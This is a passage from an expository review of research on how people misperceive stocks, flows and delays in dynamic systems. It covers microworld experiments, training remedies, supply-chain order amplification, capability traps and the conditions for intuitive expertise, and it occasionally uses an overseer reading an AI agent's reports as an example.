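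These are large effects, but the comparison between the graphs is not a clean one because each version had its own story. The one with 16 per cent success was about the members of a club, and the one with 40 per cent was about a squirrel collecting nuts. Most people failed even in the better version. Fischer and Degen had also expected people to copy the shape of the stock less often if the graph showed the inflow and the stock moving in opposite directions, but this made no difference. The abstract attributes the failure "largely" to the format, while the full paper attributes it "at least partially" to the format.

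Cronin and colleagues had already answered some of this. Their warm-up exercise gave the starting number, zero, and half the participants still failed. But the exercise used a graph, and none of their experiments was purely verbal, since their text version was a list of 24 numbers.

Both sides can be right, because they measure different things. Most people seem to know that the number of people in a store falls when more leave than enter, and they can use this when a question is put in those terms, but many don't think of it when they look at a chart. An overseer who reads charts of an AI agent's work is closer to the second case, since nobody tells her which numbers are flows and which are stocks.

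Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reproduced the failure with 400 people and found several variables that affected their answers. In *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?*, people did better with pictures that showed each flow as a small stock per unit of time. This supports Fischer's view that the display matters, but it also suggests that people confuse stocks and flows unless someone converts the flows into stocks for them.

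### Wrong curves and wrong directions

In their last experiment, Cronin and colleagues removed the numbers altogether. They gave 282 MIT students one of eight simple graphs of people entering and leaving, without a scale, and asked them to draw the number of people in the store. A drawing only needed the right general shape. Five of the eight graphs give an idea of the range:

| Flows | Correct drawing | Wrong answers |
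|---|---|---|
| Both constant, more people leaving | Falls in a straight line | 17% |
| Inflow rises but stays below the outflow until the end | Falls more and more slowly | 42% |
| Inflow falls but stays above the outflow until the end | Rises more and more slowly | 44% |
| Inflow rises above a constant outflow | Rises faster and faster | 56% |
| Inflow rises in an S-shape above a constant outflow | Rises faster and faster, then steadily | 81% |

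Across all eight graphs, 54 per cent of the drawings were right, and 71 per cent of the wrong ones copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

The total combines errors of very different importance. When the inflow rose above a constant outflow, almost everyone who went wrong drew a straight line upwards. They knew the store was filling and missed only that it was filling faster and faster. It is much worse to think that the store is emptying when it is filling. When the inflow fell but stayed above the outflow, about 15 per cent of the students given that graph made this mistake, a third of those who got it wrong. In the opposite case, about 18 per cent drew the store filling when it was emptying. These percentages are rough because only about 35 students had each graph. People with less technical training would probably do worse.

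So when a task involves accumulation but no delay, perhaps one in six highly trained students get the direction wrong, and about half get the shape wrong or miss the peak. This may matter less than it sounds for people who control a system. A manager who can see her stock and change it at once can work like the carpenter with his nail, without understanding accumulation. Diehl's participants came closest to this situation when their production had no effect on sales, and they did best then, though still far from perfectly.

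The mistake is more dangerous when someone has to infer the stock from its flows. Suppose an agent's weekly reports show that it introduced 30 defects in March and 20 in April, while the team repaired 15 in each month. An overseer who uses the correlation heuristic will think the software is improving, even though the number of unrepaired defects grew by another 5 in April. She could see this growth in a running count of open defects, but the count would include only defects that somebody has found.

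### Overusing a resource without competitors

Seeing the stock isn't always enough, because a living stock sets its own inflow. Suppose a fishery holds 500 tonnes of fish and could hold at most 1,000, and the fish increase each year by

growth = 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock/1,000).

At 500 tonnes the stock grows by 100 tonnes a year, the most it ever can. If the owner catches 120 tonnes a year, the stock shrinks by only 20 tonnes in the first year, and her catch stays the same. After eight years about 314 tonnes are left, and they grow by only 86 tonnes a year. She now cuts her catch by a quarter, to 90 tonnes, and expects the fish to recover, but the stock keeps shrinking because she still catches more than it grows.

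Economists usually explain overfishing with the tragedy of the commons. Each boat keeps all the fish it catches but bears only part of the loss from a smaller stock, so each has an incentive to catch too much. In 1998, Erling Moxnes, a system dynamics researcher, tested whether this was the only cause. He gave each participant sole control of a simulated fish stock, so nobody else could take the fish they left in the sea. Participants still built fleets that were too large and let the stock fall below its most profitable level. Competition can't explain this result, though it may well make overfishing worse where fishermen share a stock.

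The fishery experiment tested more than one kind of accumulation, because a fleet is also a stock and takes years to wear out. Moxnes later used a simpler task in which participants set the size of a reindeer herd on a lichen pasture that earlier owners had overgrazed. The lichen could recover only if the herd ate less each year than grew back. Many participants reduced their herds too little, just as the owner of the fishery reduced her catch too little.

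In the beer game, orders that people had forgotten about produced swings in both directions. With mistakes of this kind, the stock can instead decline for years without swings that people would notice, and the correction needed gets larger. The fishery's owner could have stopped the decline in the first year by catching 100 tonnes instead of 120. Eight years later, she has to catch less than 86 tonnes for the stock to grow.

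## Experiments on training, displays and decision aids

Better reports might have shown the fishery's owner in time that she was catching too much. An on-screen forecast, a lesson on how fish populations grow, practice runs, or a rule that set the catch for her might also have helped. Researchers have tried all these kinds of remedies in microworlds.

A remedy can improve someone's decisions while she is using it without teaching her anything. For example, the beer game player who ignored her supply line ordered 60 extra cases to cover a shortage of 30. If her screen had shown the shortage that would remain once everything on order had arrived, she would have ordered only 29 cases, the same as a player who counts her whole supply line. But the screen would have done the subtraction for her, and if it broke down she would go back to ordering too much.

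An experimenter who compared costs only while the display was in use would conclude that it had corrected the participant's misunderstanding of the system. Testing whether she had learned anything would require removing the display or giving her a different supply chain to run. Few experiments do either.

### More information about results

The simplest remedy is to tell people more about how their decisions turned out. *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks* (Qudrat-Ullah, 2016) cites a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor for the finding that this is enough in simple tasks, where a person learns to predict a result from several clues, but not in complex ones. The shop whose software an AI agent maintains illustrates why. The overseer sees one weekly total that mixes the effects of seven fixes. Daily totals would give her seven times as many figures, but she would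 still make only one choice a week, so they would do little to separate one fix from another.

*Assessing understanding and learning about dynamic systems* (Kopainsky and Saldarriaga, 2012) reviewed experiments on what people learn from single-player simulators, and listed outcome feedback on its own among the methods that don't work well. Beer game players improved a great deal over 20 games with little beyond their results to guide them, but they got to finish each game and start again from the same position, rather than getting more figures about one game.

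### Cognitive feedback and advance advice

A manager who learns that her software project is four weeks late has received outcome feedback. Cognitive feedback would show her how the result relates to things she could have watched, such as the number of new programmers who still needed training. Feedforward is advice given before the project starts, such as to hire early or not at all.

In the simulated software projects of *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993), participants given cognitive feedback performed best, those given feedforward came second, and those given outcome feedback did poorly. According to Qudrat-Ullah, the cognitive feedback group also followed more consistent strategies. This makes sense because a manager who has seen which numbers matter can keep using them, while one who knows only that she is late may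 change her approach after every bad month.

In *Feedback in dynamic decision making*, a thesis supervised by Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, Goodwin (1991) compared the same three conditions in a software project game and also found that cognitive feedback worked best. Both results probably come from the same research programme, so the thesis adds little independent support. Both studies measured how well people managed with the feedback, so they don't show how people would have done without it.

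The evidence on feedforward is mixed. In *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario*, Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger had students with no military experience defend an airfield ten times in a commercial war game. A lieutenant colonel with 22 years' service had written ten pieces of advice, such as to deal with attack helicopters immediately. One group read all ten before every battle, and the other played without the advice. The advice did not reliably change how often students won or how well they predicted the outcome, but the group that read it won faster in the last five battles.

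With nine students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The researchers also suspected that novices had read the advice without understanding it, or that it suited people with more experience. They cite a 2005 study by Gonzalez in which feedforward improved learning and retention in another dynamic task, while outcome feedback had no effect. The Gonzalez study is some of the better evidence that advice can have a lasting effect, though the effect it found was on the same task.

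Kopainsky and Saldarriaga think advice works better when it points out which information to use than when it gives a complete decision rule, though they call the evidence fairly mixed. In a 2002 experiment by Bois, people who learned in training which information to use made better decisions afterwards. In a 2004 experiment by Langley and Morecroft, however, people given such hints started ahead but did not improve their scores in later rounds.

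### Displays and forecasts

Many participants in Sterman's investment experiment ignored the capital they had on order, even though they could see how much there was. Since showing people all the information is not enough, a display may also have to add up the effects still to come or project the system forward. The best evidence for this comes from the two-button task, where a cue that tracked the task's underlying state helped people resist the short-term option.

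Experiments with more elaborate microworlds have had mixed results. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga describe a 2007 study in which Sawicka and Rydzak tried different ways of picturing delays and found no significant gain in understanding or performance. Jensen (2002) also found none. But Howie and colleagues (2000) redesigned a simulator's screen with graphs, metaphors and animation that hinted at its causal structure, and people understood the system better and performed better on their second attempt. The cue in the two-button task reduced everything that mattered to one number, whereas a picture of a delay leaves the viewer to work out what to do about it. This difference may explain some of the disappointing results, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of display directly.

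A display also takes attention. Lerch and Harter (2001), in *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, argue that people who control a system in real time have to keep track of it and choose their next action with the same limited attention. They tested support for both activities and found that some kinds made performance worse. They concluded that designers need a detailed understanding of how people think during the task. Their warning probably applies less to someone who can pause the system while reading the display.

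In what-if analysis, a popular kind of spreadsheet forecast, the user enters a possible decision and the computer calculates what would follow. Davis, Kottemann and Remus tested it on a simulated production scheduling task in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*. The analysis improved performance for about half the participants and worsened it for the rest, but all except one believed it had helped them. Participants kept this belief even when their results showed they had done worse with the tool.

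A tool with no effect could produce a similar split, because chance would raise about half the scores and lower the rest. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people's opinions of what-if analysis than about the harm it does. An overseer who believes that a forecast panel improves her approvals may be right, but her belief is weak evidence that it does.

### Explaining how the system works

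Telling people that a system contains a delay does little to improve how they manage it. Brehmer's warnings to his fire chiefs didn't help, and Diehl's participants knew the strength and delay of the feedback but still adjusted too little for it. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga cite a 2009 experiment by Moxnes and Jensen in which written information about a delay didn't improve performance.

Fuller explanations work better. In 2000, Größler, Maier and Milling compared three groups who used a business simulator. Two groups heard a lecture about the structure of the underlying model, and their understanding improved significantly. The third group, which had only written instructions, didn't improve significantly in understanding and performed significantly worse than the other two.

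Langley and Morecroft went further by taking the aid away. During training, they gave some participants a causal map, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which. These participants improved fastest and kept up their performance without the map. They had probably learned something about the system, because their performance would have dropped if they had only been relying on the map. The experiment didn't show whether they could use what they had learned in a different system.

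Jensen tried a different system in 2005. Participants practised with an experimenter beside them who explained things when necessary, and then did a new task with a similar structure. Their understanding improved, but no more than it could eventually have improved through practice alone. Explanations may therefore save time without raising the limit on what people can learn, which would still help someone who can't do 20 practice runs.

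A good explanation may work by changing what people look at. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga use Moxnes's reindeer task as an example. Most people look at the number of reindeer and assume that fewer reindeer must mean more lichen. People who compare how much lichen grows each year with how much the herd eats can see that a smaller herd may still eat more than grows back. A lecture on pasture ecology wouldn't help people much if they kept looking only at the herd.

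Trainers can make this shift more likely by giving people an analogy or showing them a case in which their own theory fails. For example, a manager who expects lichen to recover after any cut in the herd could first work out what happens to the water level in a bathtub when someone turns the tap down but water still runs in faster than it drains. In separate experiments from 2009, Moxnes and two co-authors found that such methods significantly improved understanding. In one of those experiments, written information about the delay had failed. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga rate the approach among the most effective.

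People may not need to understand the whole system. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reports Gary and Wood's 2016 finding that people with a more accurate idea of how a system worked made better decisions, and that being right about the key dynamics was enough. In a 2007 experiment, Gary and Wood had found that diagrams of a system's feedback loops made people's ideas more accurate. For the shop's overseer, the key fact might be that quick fixes cause errors from the third week onwards, and she might not need to understand the rest of the software.

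There is also evidence against structural explanations. In a 1995 study by Maxwell, people learned more about the system from being shown which information to use than from an explanation of its structure. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga conclude that explanations help if people also get to practise, and that the type of diagram matters less than having an explanation at all. Even after successful training, people understood the systems much less well than experts did.

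### Practice in compressed time

A simulator can run through a working day in a few minutes, so people can practise many times, as Fu and Gonzalez's beer game players did. Practice also improved performance in a simulated water purification plant, which researchers modelled on mail sorting at the United States Postal Service. The operator must move water through 22 tanks before a series of deadlines, but can run only five pumps at once, and each pump needs ten simulated minutes of cleaning after use (Gonzalez and Quesada, 2003, *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making: The Recognition Process*).

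In early tests, people processed about 76 per cent of the water on time in their first run and levelled off at about 95 per cent after more than 50 runs. A run simulated an eight-hour shift and lasted eight minutes in the main experiment, so at that pace 50 runs would take nearly seven hours and represent ten working weeks.

To find out what people were learning, Gonzalez and Quesada had 64 students run the plant 18 times over three days. They measured how similar each decision was to the same student's decisions in the previous run, based on its timing and the amount of water in the tank. Decisions became more similar as performance improved, and students whose decisions were more similar from run to run tended to score higher. Similarity accounted for about 18 per cent of the differences in score between students.

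Gonzalez and Quesada think people learn to recognise familiar situations and repeat what worked before, as instance-based learning theory predicts. But doing well could also lead people to repeat their decisions, since a student who is already doing well has less reason to change what she does. If Gonzalez and Quesada are right, practice should help much less when a new task looks different, even if it has the same delays. They cite a 1997 study by Gibson and colleagues as evidence that many people transfer their skills poorly even to a similar task.

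Trainers can also change what people practise by starting with a simplified version of the system, for instance one without delays, and adding the complications gradually. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga list several experiments in which this improved both understanding and performance. In one of them, from 2009, Yasarcan used a statistical analysis to check that the gains didn't come from practice alone.

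These simulators had plain screens that showed little more than results. When some of the researchers added to one of these screens in a later experiment, people learned no more than before. Time pressure and heavy workload make dynamic tasks harder to learn, which is a reason to run the first rounds slowly.

Gradual training is tested more strictly than simple repetition, because participants practise on easier versions of a system and then have to finish on the full version, though it is still the same system. A trainer also has to know which complications matter before leaving any out, and in a new workplace she may not.

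### Structured debriefing

People who finish a practice run often don't know why it went as it did. In a debriefing, a trainer goes through the run with them. The trainer may show them an expert's solution to compare with their own (an outcome-oriented debriefing) or explain the feedback loops and delays that produced the result (a process-oriented debriefing).

Qudrat-Ullah tested two kinds of debriefing on up to 99 executive MBA students in Canada, who managed a simulated fishing fleet for 30 periods per run. They decided how many ships to buy and how many to use, and each ship's catch depended on how many fish were left. After a training run and one formal run, one group had a process-oriented debriefing, another had an outcome-oriented one, and the third took a short break without talking. All three groups then played again.

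Both debriefed groups earned more than the group that took a break, and the process-oriented group earned the most. It also scored highest on questions about how the system worked and on its strategies for buying and using ships. Its students made decisions faster than the outcome-oriented group, although Qudrat-Ullah had expected them to need more time because they would be thinking about causes.

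Attention from a trainer may be enough to improve a group's performance, but it can't easily explain why the process-oriented group beat the other debriefed group. The bigger weakness is that everyone played the same game before and after, so the experiment didn't test whether debriefing helps people apply what they have learned elsewhere, as Qudrat-Ullah expects. No group did significantly better than the benchmark rule, which he thinks is unsurprising after only a couple of runs.

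### Rules in place of judgement

If trained people still can't beat a simple rule, an organisation could use the rule to make the decisions. The benchmark rules in the beer game and the product launch easily beat most participants. In the beer game, the rule's advantage came mainly from counting all the beer on order, and only slightly from being more consistent than the players.

A rule helps people less when they only receive it as advice. Telling all four beer game players the best policy made orders swing less, but most players still neglected their supply line. Hsiao and Richardson found that teaching people decision rules helped in nearly every study they reviewed, whereas Kopainsky and Saldarriaga list complete decision rules among the things that do little for understanding. The two reviews may concern different outcomes, since someone can get better results by following a rule without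 knowing why it works or when to stop following it.

A rule for the fishery illustrates this. The owner can calculate how much her fish grew last year by adding the catch to the change in the stock. In the first year she caught 120 tonnes and the stock fell from 500 to 480, so the fish grew by 100 tonnes. If her rule is to catch 90 per cent of the previous year's growth, she catches 90 tonnes in the second year and the stock rises to about 490. She can follow this rule without a forecast or an equation for how fish grow.

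But the rule always leaves a tenth of the growth in the sea, so the stock keeps rising. Above 500 tonnes, the fish grow more slowly as the sea fills up, and the catch falls with the growth. After about 50 years she would be catching only about 50 tonnes a year, half of what the fishery could supply. Although the rule rescued the stock, it would slowly ruin her business unless somebody who understood why it worked changed it.

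Rules therefore transfer only to systems with the same structure. Ordering habits that would suit a small firm caused booms and busts when Sterman's participants applied them to a whole industry that made its own machines. An organisation that replaces judgement with a rule still needs someone to notice when the system has changed.

### What the experiments measured

Much of the research doesn't show whether gains last. O'Neill and colleagues analysed 32 of an initial 54 studies, published from 2010 to 2024, in which people learned from a model by building it or by using one someone else had built. Twenty-seven treated learning as a change in understanding. Only eight measured how well people made decisions, all in a laboratory, so the review contains no field evidence that working with a model improves real decisions.

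Most of the studies tested people within minutes or hours. Only three involved both building a model and using a ready-made one, so it is hard to say which works better. One person classified all the studies, and O'Neill and colleagues warn that individual classifications are a matter of interpretation. But even if a few were wrong, the shortage of field tests and long follow-ups would remain.

A test of understanding can't replace a test of decisions, because people can control a system without being able to explain it, as in the sugar factory, or explain it without being able to control it. Researchers often test understanding by asking people to draw a diagram of the system and scoring it against an expert's, but O'Neill and colleagues cite 2023 work by Haque and colleagues showing that different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same diagrams.

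O'Neill and colleagues recommend retesting people after weeks or months, and on new problems with a similar structure. They also suggest measuring decisions inside organisations that already use models. The transfer column of this table covers both whether a gain outlasted the aid and whether it carried over to a different task. Most of its entries will remain uncertain until researchers do such studies more often.

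| Remedy | Effect on performance or understanding | Transfer | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More outcome feedback alone | Little or none in complex tasks | No gain to transfer | Fairly strong, with similar results in several tasks |
| Cognitive feedback | Better decisions than with outcome feedback or feedforward | Unknown | Moderate, mostly from one research group |
| Feedforward (advance advice) | Mixed, from a lasting gain to an early lead that didn't grow | Retention in one task, no clear evidence for new tasks | Weak to moderate |
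| Displays and forecasts | Mixed, and some made decisions worse | Unknown, and gains may end with the display | Moderate for a simple cue, weak for forecasts |
| Explaining the structure | Better understanding, mainly when people also practise | One gain survived removal of the aid; a similar task gave a modest result | Moderate |
| Repeated practice on a simulator | Large gains over 10 to 50 runs | Often poor, even to similar tasks | Strong for the practised task |
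| Gradually harder practice | Better understanding and decisions | Carries over to the full version of the same system | Moderate |
| Process-oriented debriefing | Better decisions and understanding, but no better than the benchmark rule | Unknown for other tasks | Weak to moderate, mainly from one experiment |
| Simple rule that decides | Very large gains over unaided people | Only to systems with the same structure | Strong in simulations |

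## Evidence from managers, firms and clinicians

Most participants in these experiments were students. Experienced managers might avoid the students' errors because they have seen the results of more decisions, or because their firm's software and colleagues catch their mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving managers the same games and by looking for the same errors in firms and hospitals.

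### Managers and students in the same games

In Croson and Donohue's informal beer game, factories' orders varied 2.3 times as much as retailers' orders when logistics professionals played, compared with 5.4 times when students played. But the professionals paid no more attention than the students to beer already on order. On average they ordered 0.18 of a case more for each case missing from their stock and only 0.016 of a case less for each case on order, so they took account of about 9 per cent of their supply line, compared with 13 per cent for the students. With 16 professionals, that difference means little. The professionals' orders may have varied less simply because they reacted less to shortages, since the students ordered 0.24 of a case for each missing one.

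Ranchers are an interesting test because they deal with long delays, such as the three years it takes to change the supply of beef. *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) compared teams from two courses taught by the same instructor. Most players on the Texas course were ranchers or conservation professionals with at least ten years' experience, while most on the South Dakota course were undergraduates. The average ages were 46 and 24.

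After discarding 20 teams with unreliable records, Turner and colleagues were left with 38 teams from Texas and 6 from South Dakota. The experienced teams' costs averaged $4,988, and the younger teams' costs averaged $3,623. Costs varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance. The best quarter of all the teams averaged $1,410, and the worst quarter averaged $10,143.

The two groups differed more clearly in their orders after the shortage. Customers were buying 8 cases a week, but the experienced factory players kept ordering about 14, while the younger ones cut their orders to about 5. Turner and colleagues suggest that the older players stuck to what had worked during the shortage, or kept extra beer in case a teammate panicked. They also point to research on ageing and decision making, but much of it is about people over 60, so ageing is a doubtful explanation for managers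 in their forties.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with student teams in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, so they needed to know whether students are a fair stand-in for managers. They cite three studies for the claim that the two groups get comparable results. One is Croson and Donohue's, where the comparison depends on the session with 16 unpaid professionals. The claim is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than three citations suggest.

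Knowing the subject of a simulation may help more than general experience. In a 1993 study by Bakken that Hsiao and Richardson describe, students with a business background did better at a real estate game than at one about oil tankers. But in a 1995 study by Maxwell, two days of training in simulation and social welfare made no difference to how well students ran a simulated welfare programme. Hsiao and Richardson think years of study may help where a short course doesn't.

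They also report that economic aid professionals did better than novices because they were better at weighing conflicting goals. Funke says both groups did terribly in what seems to be the same study. These accounts can both be true, since the professionals could have beaten the novices and still ruined the simulated country. When experienced managers ran Rahmandad and Gary's service firm, delays pushed them towards quick returns too.

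### How much real firms amplify orders

If managers make the beer game's errors at work, firms' orders should vary more than their sales. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) looked for this pattern in American industry data. It found the pattern in wholesale industries, but generally not in retail industries and not in most manufacturing industries.

Seasonal demand explains part of this result. A toy maker that sells mostly in December can produce steadily all year, so its production varies less than its sales. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) notes that 61 of Cachon and colleagues' 75 industries amplified the variability of demand after seasonal adjustment, but only 39 did before it. Industry totals can also hide amplification by individual firms, because one firm's surge in orders may coincide with another's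 cut.

Bray and Mendelson therefore studied 4,689 listed American companies from 1974 to 2008. They compared the variance of each firm's quarterly orders with the variance of its sales. Orders varied more than sales in 65 per cent of firms. The table gives the average difference as a percentage of the variance in sales:

| Sector | Total difference | Part due to predictable seasons |
|---|---|---|
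| Retail | −3% | −13% |
| Wholesale | +18% | −4% |
| Manufacturing | +20% | −4% |
| Extraction (such as mining and oil) | +10% | −2% |
| All firms | +16% | −5% |

Individual firms often differed widely from the averages. The median firm's orders varied only 7 per cent more than its sales, and about a quarter of firms were between half and twice the average. This spread is a reason to distrust case studies of single firms, which researchers are more likely to write when the firm has a dramatic problem.

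These figures are much smaller than those from the laboratory. Wholesalers in Croson and Donohue's student games placed orders that varied 73 per cent more than the orders they received. Quarterly totals for a whole company could hide swings in individual products, but Bray and Mendelson's estimates hardly changed when they merged similar firms in pairs. Monthly and quarterly industry data also gave similar results. Bray and Mendelson had no data on single products, so the comparison with the beer game remains rough.

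Average amplification was about a third lower in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994. Bray and Mendelson split their data at 1995 because the price of information technology began to fall faster then. Better ordering software might have made firms' orders less variable, but Bray and Mendelson didn't test this, and Cachon and colleagues had found little change over time in their industry data.

### Amplified orders without any mistake

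A firm can amplify swings in demand without misunderstanding anything. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, start with a shop where past sales don't help predict future sales, the supplier always has enough stock, placing an order costs nothing and the price never changes. The shop's best policy is to order exactly what it sold last week, so its orders vary as much as its sales. Changing any one of these four conditions can make a rational shop's orders vary more than its sales.

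Suppose a shop usually sells 100 cases a week, deliveries take two weeks, and half of any rise in sales carries over into the following week. One week it sells 120. The manager expects to sell 110, 105 and 102.5 in the next three weeks, a total of 17.5 more than usual. She orders 120 cases to replace what she sold and another 17.5 to cover the extra sales she expects, so her order to the supplier rises by 37.5 cases when customers bought only 20 more.

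Lee and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of a change in sales carries over. Their result can be written as

variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2r(1 − r^(w+1))(1 − r^(w+2)) / (1 − r),

where r is the share that carries over and w is the delivery delay in weeks. If r is one half, the ratio is 1.75 with no delay, 2.64 with a delay of two weeks and 2.91 with four. Longer delays make the swings larger because the manager has to prepare for more weeks at once. The proof assumes that the shop can return unwanted stock for free.

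The other three conditions are more familiar. If buyers expect a supplier to send only half of what they ask for, they order double. If every delivery has a fixed cost, a shop orders once a month, so its supplier receives no orders for three weeks and then a large one. If the supplier temporarily cuts its price, shops stock up.

Lee and colleagues accept from their own experience of the beer game that players neglect beer they have ordered but not yet received. But they propose that uncertainty about demand could produce the swings even if the players were rational. If managers misperceive feedback, firms should train them, but if rational managers amplify demand too, training will help less than sharing data on customers' purchases with suppliers or keeping prices stable.

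The laboratory evidence favours Sterman. The standard beer game already excludes rationing, order costs and price changes. Croson and Donohue also removed the uncertainty about demand, and their players still amplified orders. The manager in Lee and colleagues' model also takes into account every case on order, which hardly any beer game player does.

Outside the laboratory, it is unclear whether firms amplify swings in demand by mistake. Bray and Mendelson's model shows that the best policy can amplify them if running out of stock or holding too much costs a firm more than uneven production does. Their data fit a rational account in one respect, since firms smoothed seasonal swings, which they could predict. They also estimate that about 30 per cent of the unseasonal amplification came from changes in demand that firms knew about more than nine months ahead, so overreaction to recent orders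 can't explain that part.

A firm whose orders vary more than its sales may therefore be making Sterman's error, following a sensible policy, or both. *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* separates sensible increases in orders from biased ones by estimating ordering rules from laboratory data and then simulating the costs. Biased ordering by the retailer had an outsized effect on the whole chain's costs. The same analysis of a real firm would require records of each manager's stock and outstanding orders every time she placed an order.

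### The capability trap

A firm can look up what it has on order, but no order book lists the delayed effects of skipped maintenance or postponed training. Suppose a factory team works 100 hours a week, with 80 on production and 20 on maintenance, and makes 10 units per hour of production, or 800 a week. When a manager demands more, the team cuts maintenance to 5 hours and makes 950 units that week, but the machines now lose 2 per cent of their speed every week.

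Output stays above 800 units for nine weeks, long enough for the manager to conclude that pressure works. After half a year it is down to about 560. Restoring the 20 hours of maintenance is then the sensible decision, but it looks like a mistake that week because output at first falls further, to about 470. The machines are still slow, and fewer hours go into production.

Repenning and Sterman (2002) call this pattern a capability trap in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*. They studied two improvement programmes at an American car parts manufacturer. The programme to shorten production time succeeded, but the one to improve product development disappointed many of the people involved. To explain these results, Repenning and Sterman emphasise the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the rewards, and managers' beliefs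 about the causes of poor results.

Those beliefs help keep firms in the trap. A manager can't observe how her staff spend every hour. When she pushes them harder and output rises, she may infer that they weren't working hard enough before. She doesn't see that the extra output came partly from skipped maintenance, so when the machines slow down, she blames the staff again and adds more pressure. The staff learn to hide problems from her, so she knows even less about the real cause.

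Beer game players made the same mistake when they believed that customers caused the swings. Their false belief did no harm to the customers, but the manager's belief changes how her staff behave, and their behaviour then seems to confirm it.

The evidence comes mainly from interviews held after the programmes had ended, when people already knew which one had succeeded, and from a simulation model built to reproduce the pattern. We can't tell from one firm how common the trap is. Another possible explanation is that a manager who expects a promotion within a year knows output will collapse and leaves the problem to her successor. Blaming the staff would then be an excuse, not a misperception. Interviews can't easily distinguish the two explanations, and both could be true in the same factory.

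Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, combined operating records from a British bank's lending centre with interviews and observation to estimate a model of how staff respond when there is too much work. They found that a temporary staff shortage could permanently lower service standards and cost the bank revenue. Busy employees spend less time on each customer, and the shorter time gradually becomes normal. If so, a manager who judges the centre by the number of loans it processes will see an improvement as service gets worse.

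### When experience makes intuition accurate

The factory manager has plenty of experience, but it teaches her the wrong lesson. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, and Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for experience to teach good judgement. The situation must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

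On their account, people are experts only at particular tasks. A nurse may be excellent at noticing that a patient is getting worse this afternoon but poor at predicting how he will be in a year. The fire chiefs who told Brehmer that most fires are alike but a few are very hard probably have accurate intuitions only about the common ones.

Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments from wicked ones, where experience misleads. In *Educating Intuition* (2001) he retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for predicting typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician's predictions came true because he was infecting his patients by feeling their tongues and going from bed to bed without washing his hands.

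The physician seems to satisfy Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since his cue predicted the disease and he learned the outcome each time. Action feedback misled him, because his examination changed the patients. Dynamic tasks are wicked in this sense even when results come quickly. Croson and Donohue mention another reason from Hogarth, that the link between a decision and its result weakens when several people's decisions interact, as in a supply chain.

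Weather forecasters work in an unusually kind environment because their decisions are static and they soon learn whether they were right. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Physicians in a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead did far worse when they estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Most of the patients they thought almost certain to have it did not.

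This contrast is a weak test of the value of feedback, though it is often used to illustrate it. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, so a high estimate may reflect caution. Forecasters also had computer guidance and made the same kind of forecast every day.

Emergency physicians often never learn what happened to a patient after sending them home or to a ward. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, warned in *The Feedback Sanction* (2000) that doctors may take silence as a sign that they were right. But a patient with a missed fracture may go to a different hospital. This is like the manager's problem with orders in transit, but worse because the result reaches someone else.

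Routine follow-up could supply the missing results. Chern and colleagues (2005) tried it at an emergency department in Taiwan, where staff telephoned patients after they went home and told the physicians what had happened. Harmful events became less frequent. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. A 2009 review by Lavoie and colleagues, *Does Outcome Feedback Make You a Better Emergency Physician?*, found very little other research.

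Many more trials have tested a related method, audit and feedback, in which clinicians receive a summary of how well they follow recommended practice. Ivers and colleagues (2012) reviewed 140 randomised trials and found a modest typical gain of about 4 percentage points in adherence to recommended practice. This result does not show whether clinicians' judgement improved.

Learning what happened to patients should help a diagnostician more than outcome feedback helped people in microworlds. An emergency physician who learns that a patient she sent home had appendicitis can connect one result with one decision, but the factory manager gets a weekly total that reflects both this week's effort and months of neglected maintenance. A physician who treats a chronic illness is in a position more like the factory manager's, because each change of dose alters the patient's condition at the next visit.

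### Microworld scores, ability tests and job ratings

If microworlds measure a skill people use at work, people who do well in them should also do well on related tests and in their jobs. Berndt Brehmer concluded in *Dynamic Decision Making* (1992) that researchers had found no stable correlation between microworld performance and traditional psychological tests. Hsiao and Richardson reached a similar conclusion, and thought specific abilities, such as processing information, might matter more than overall IQ.

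Unreliable scores could explain part of this. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill at controlling systems is 0.6, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and the microworld score has a reliability of only 0.4. Researchers would then observe a correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.36, which a small study could easily miss.

Later work did find a connection between complex problem solving and intelligence. Stadler and colleagues (2015), in *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence*, combined 47 studies with more than 13,000 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.43, which means that the two measures share about a fifth of their variation. The correlation depended on how researchers measured complex problem solving. Some newer tests replace one large simulation with several short tasks, which makes scores more reliable, but Dörner and Funke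 distrust such simplified tasks.

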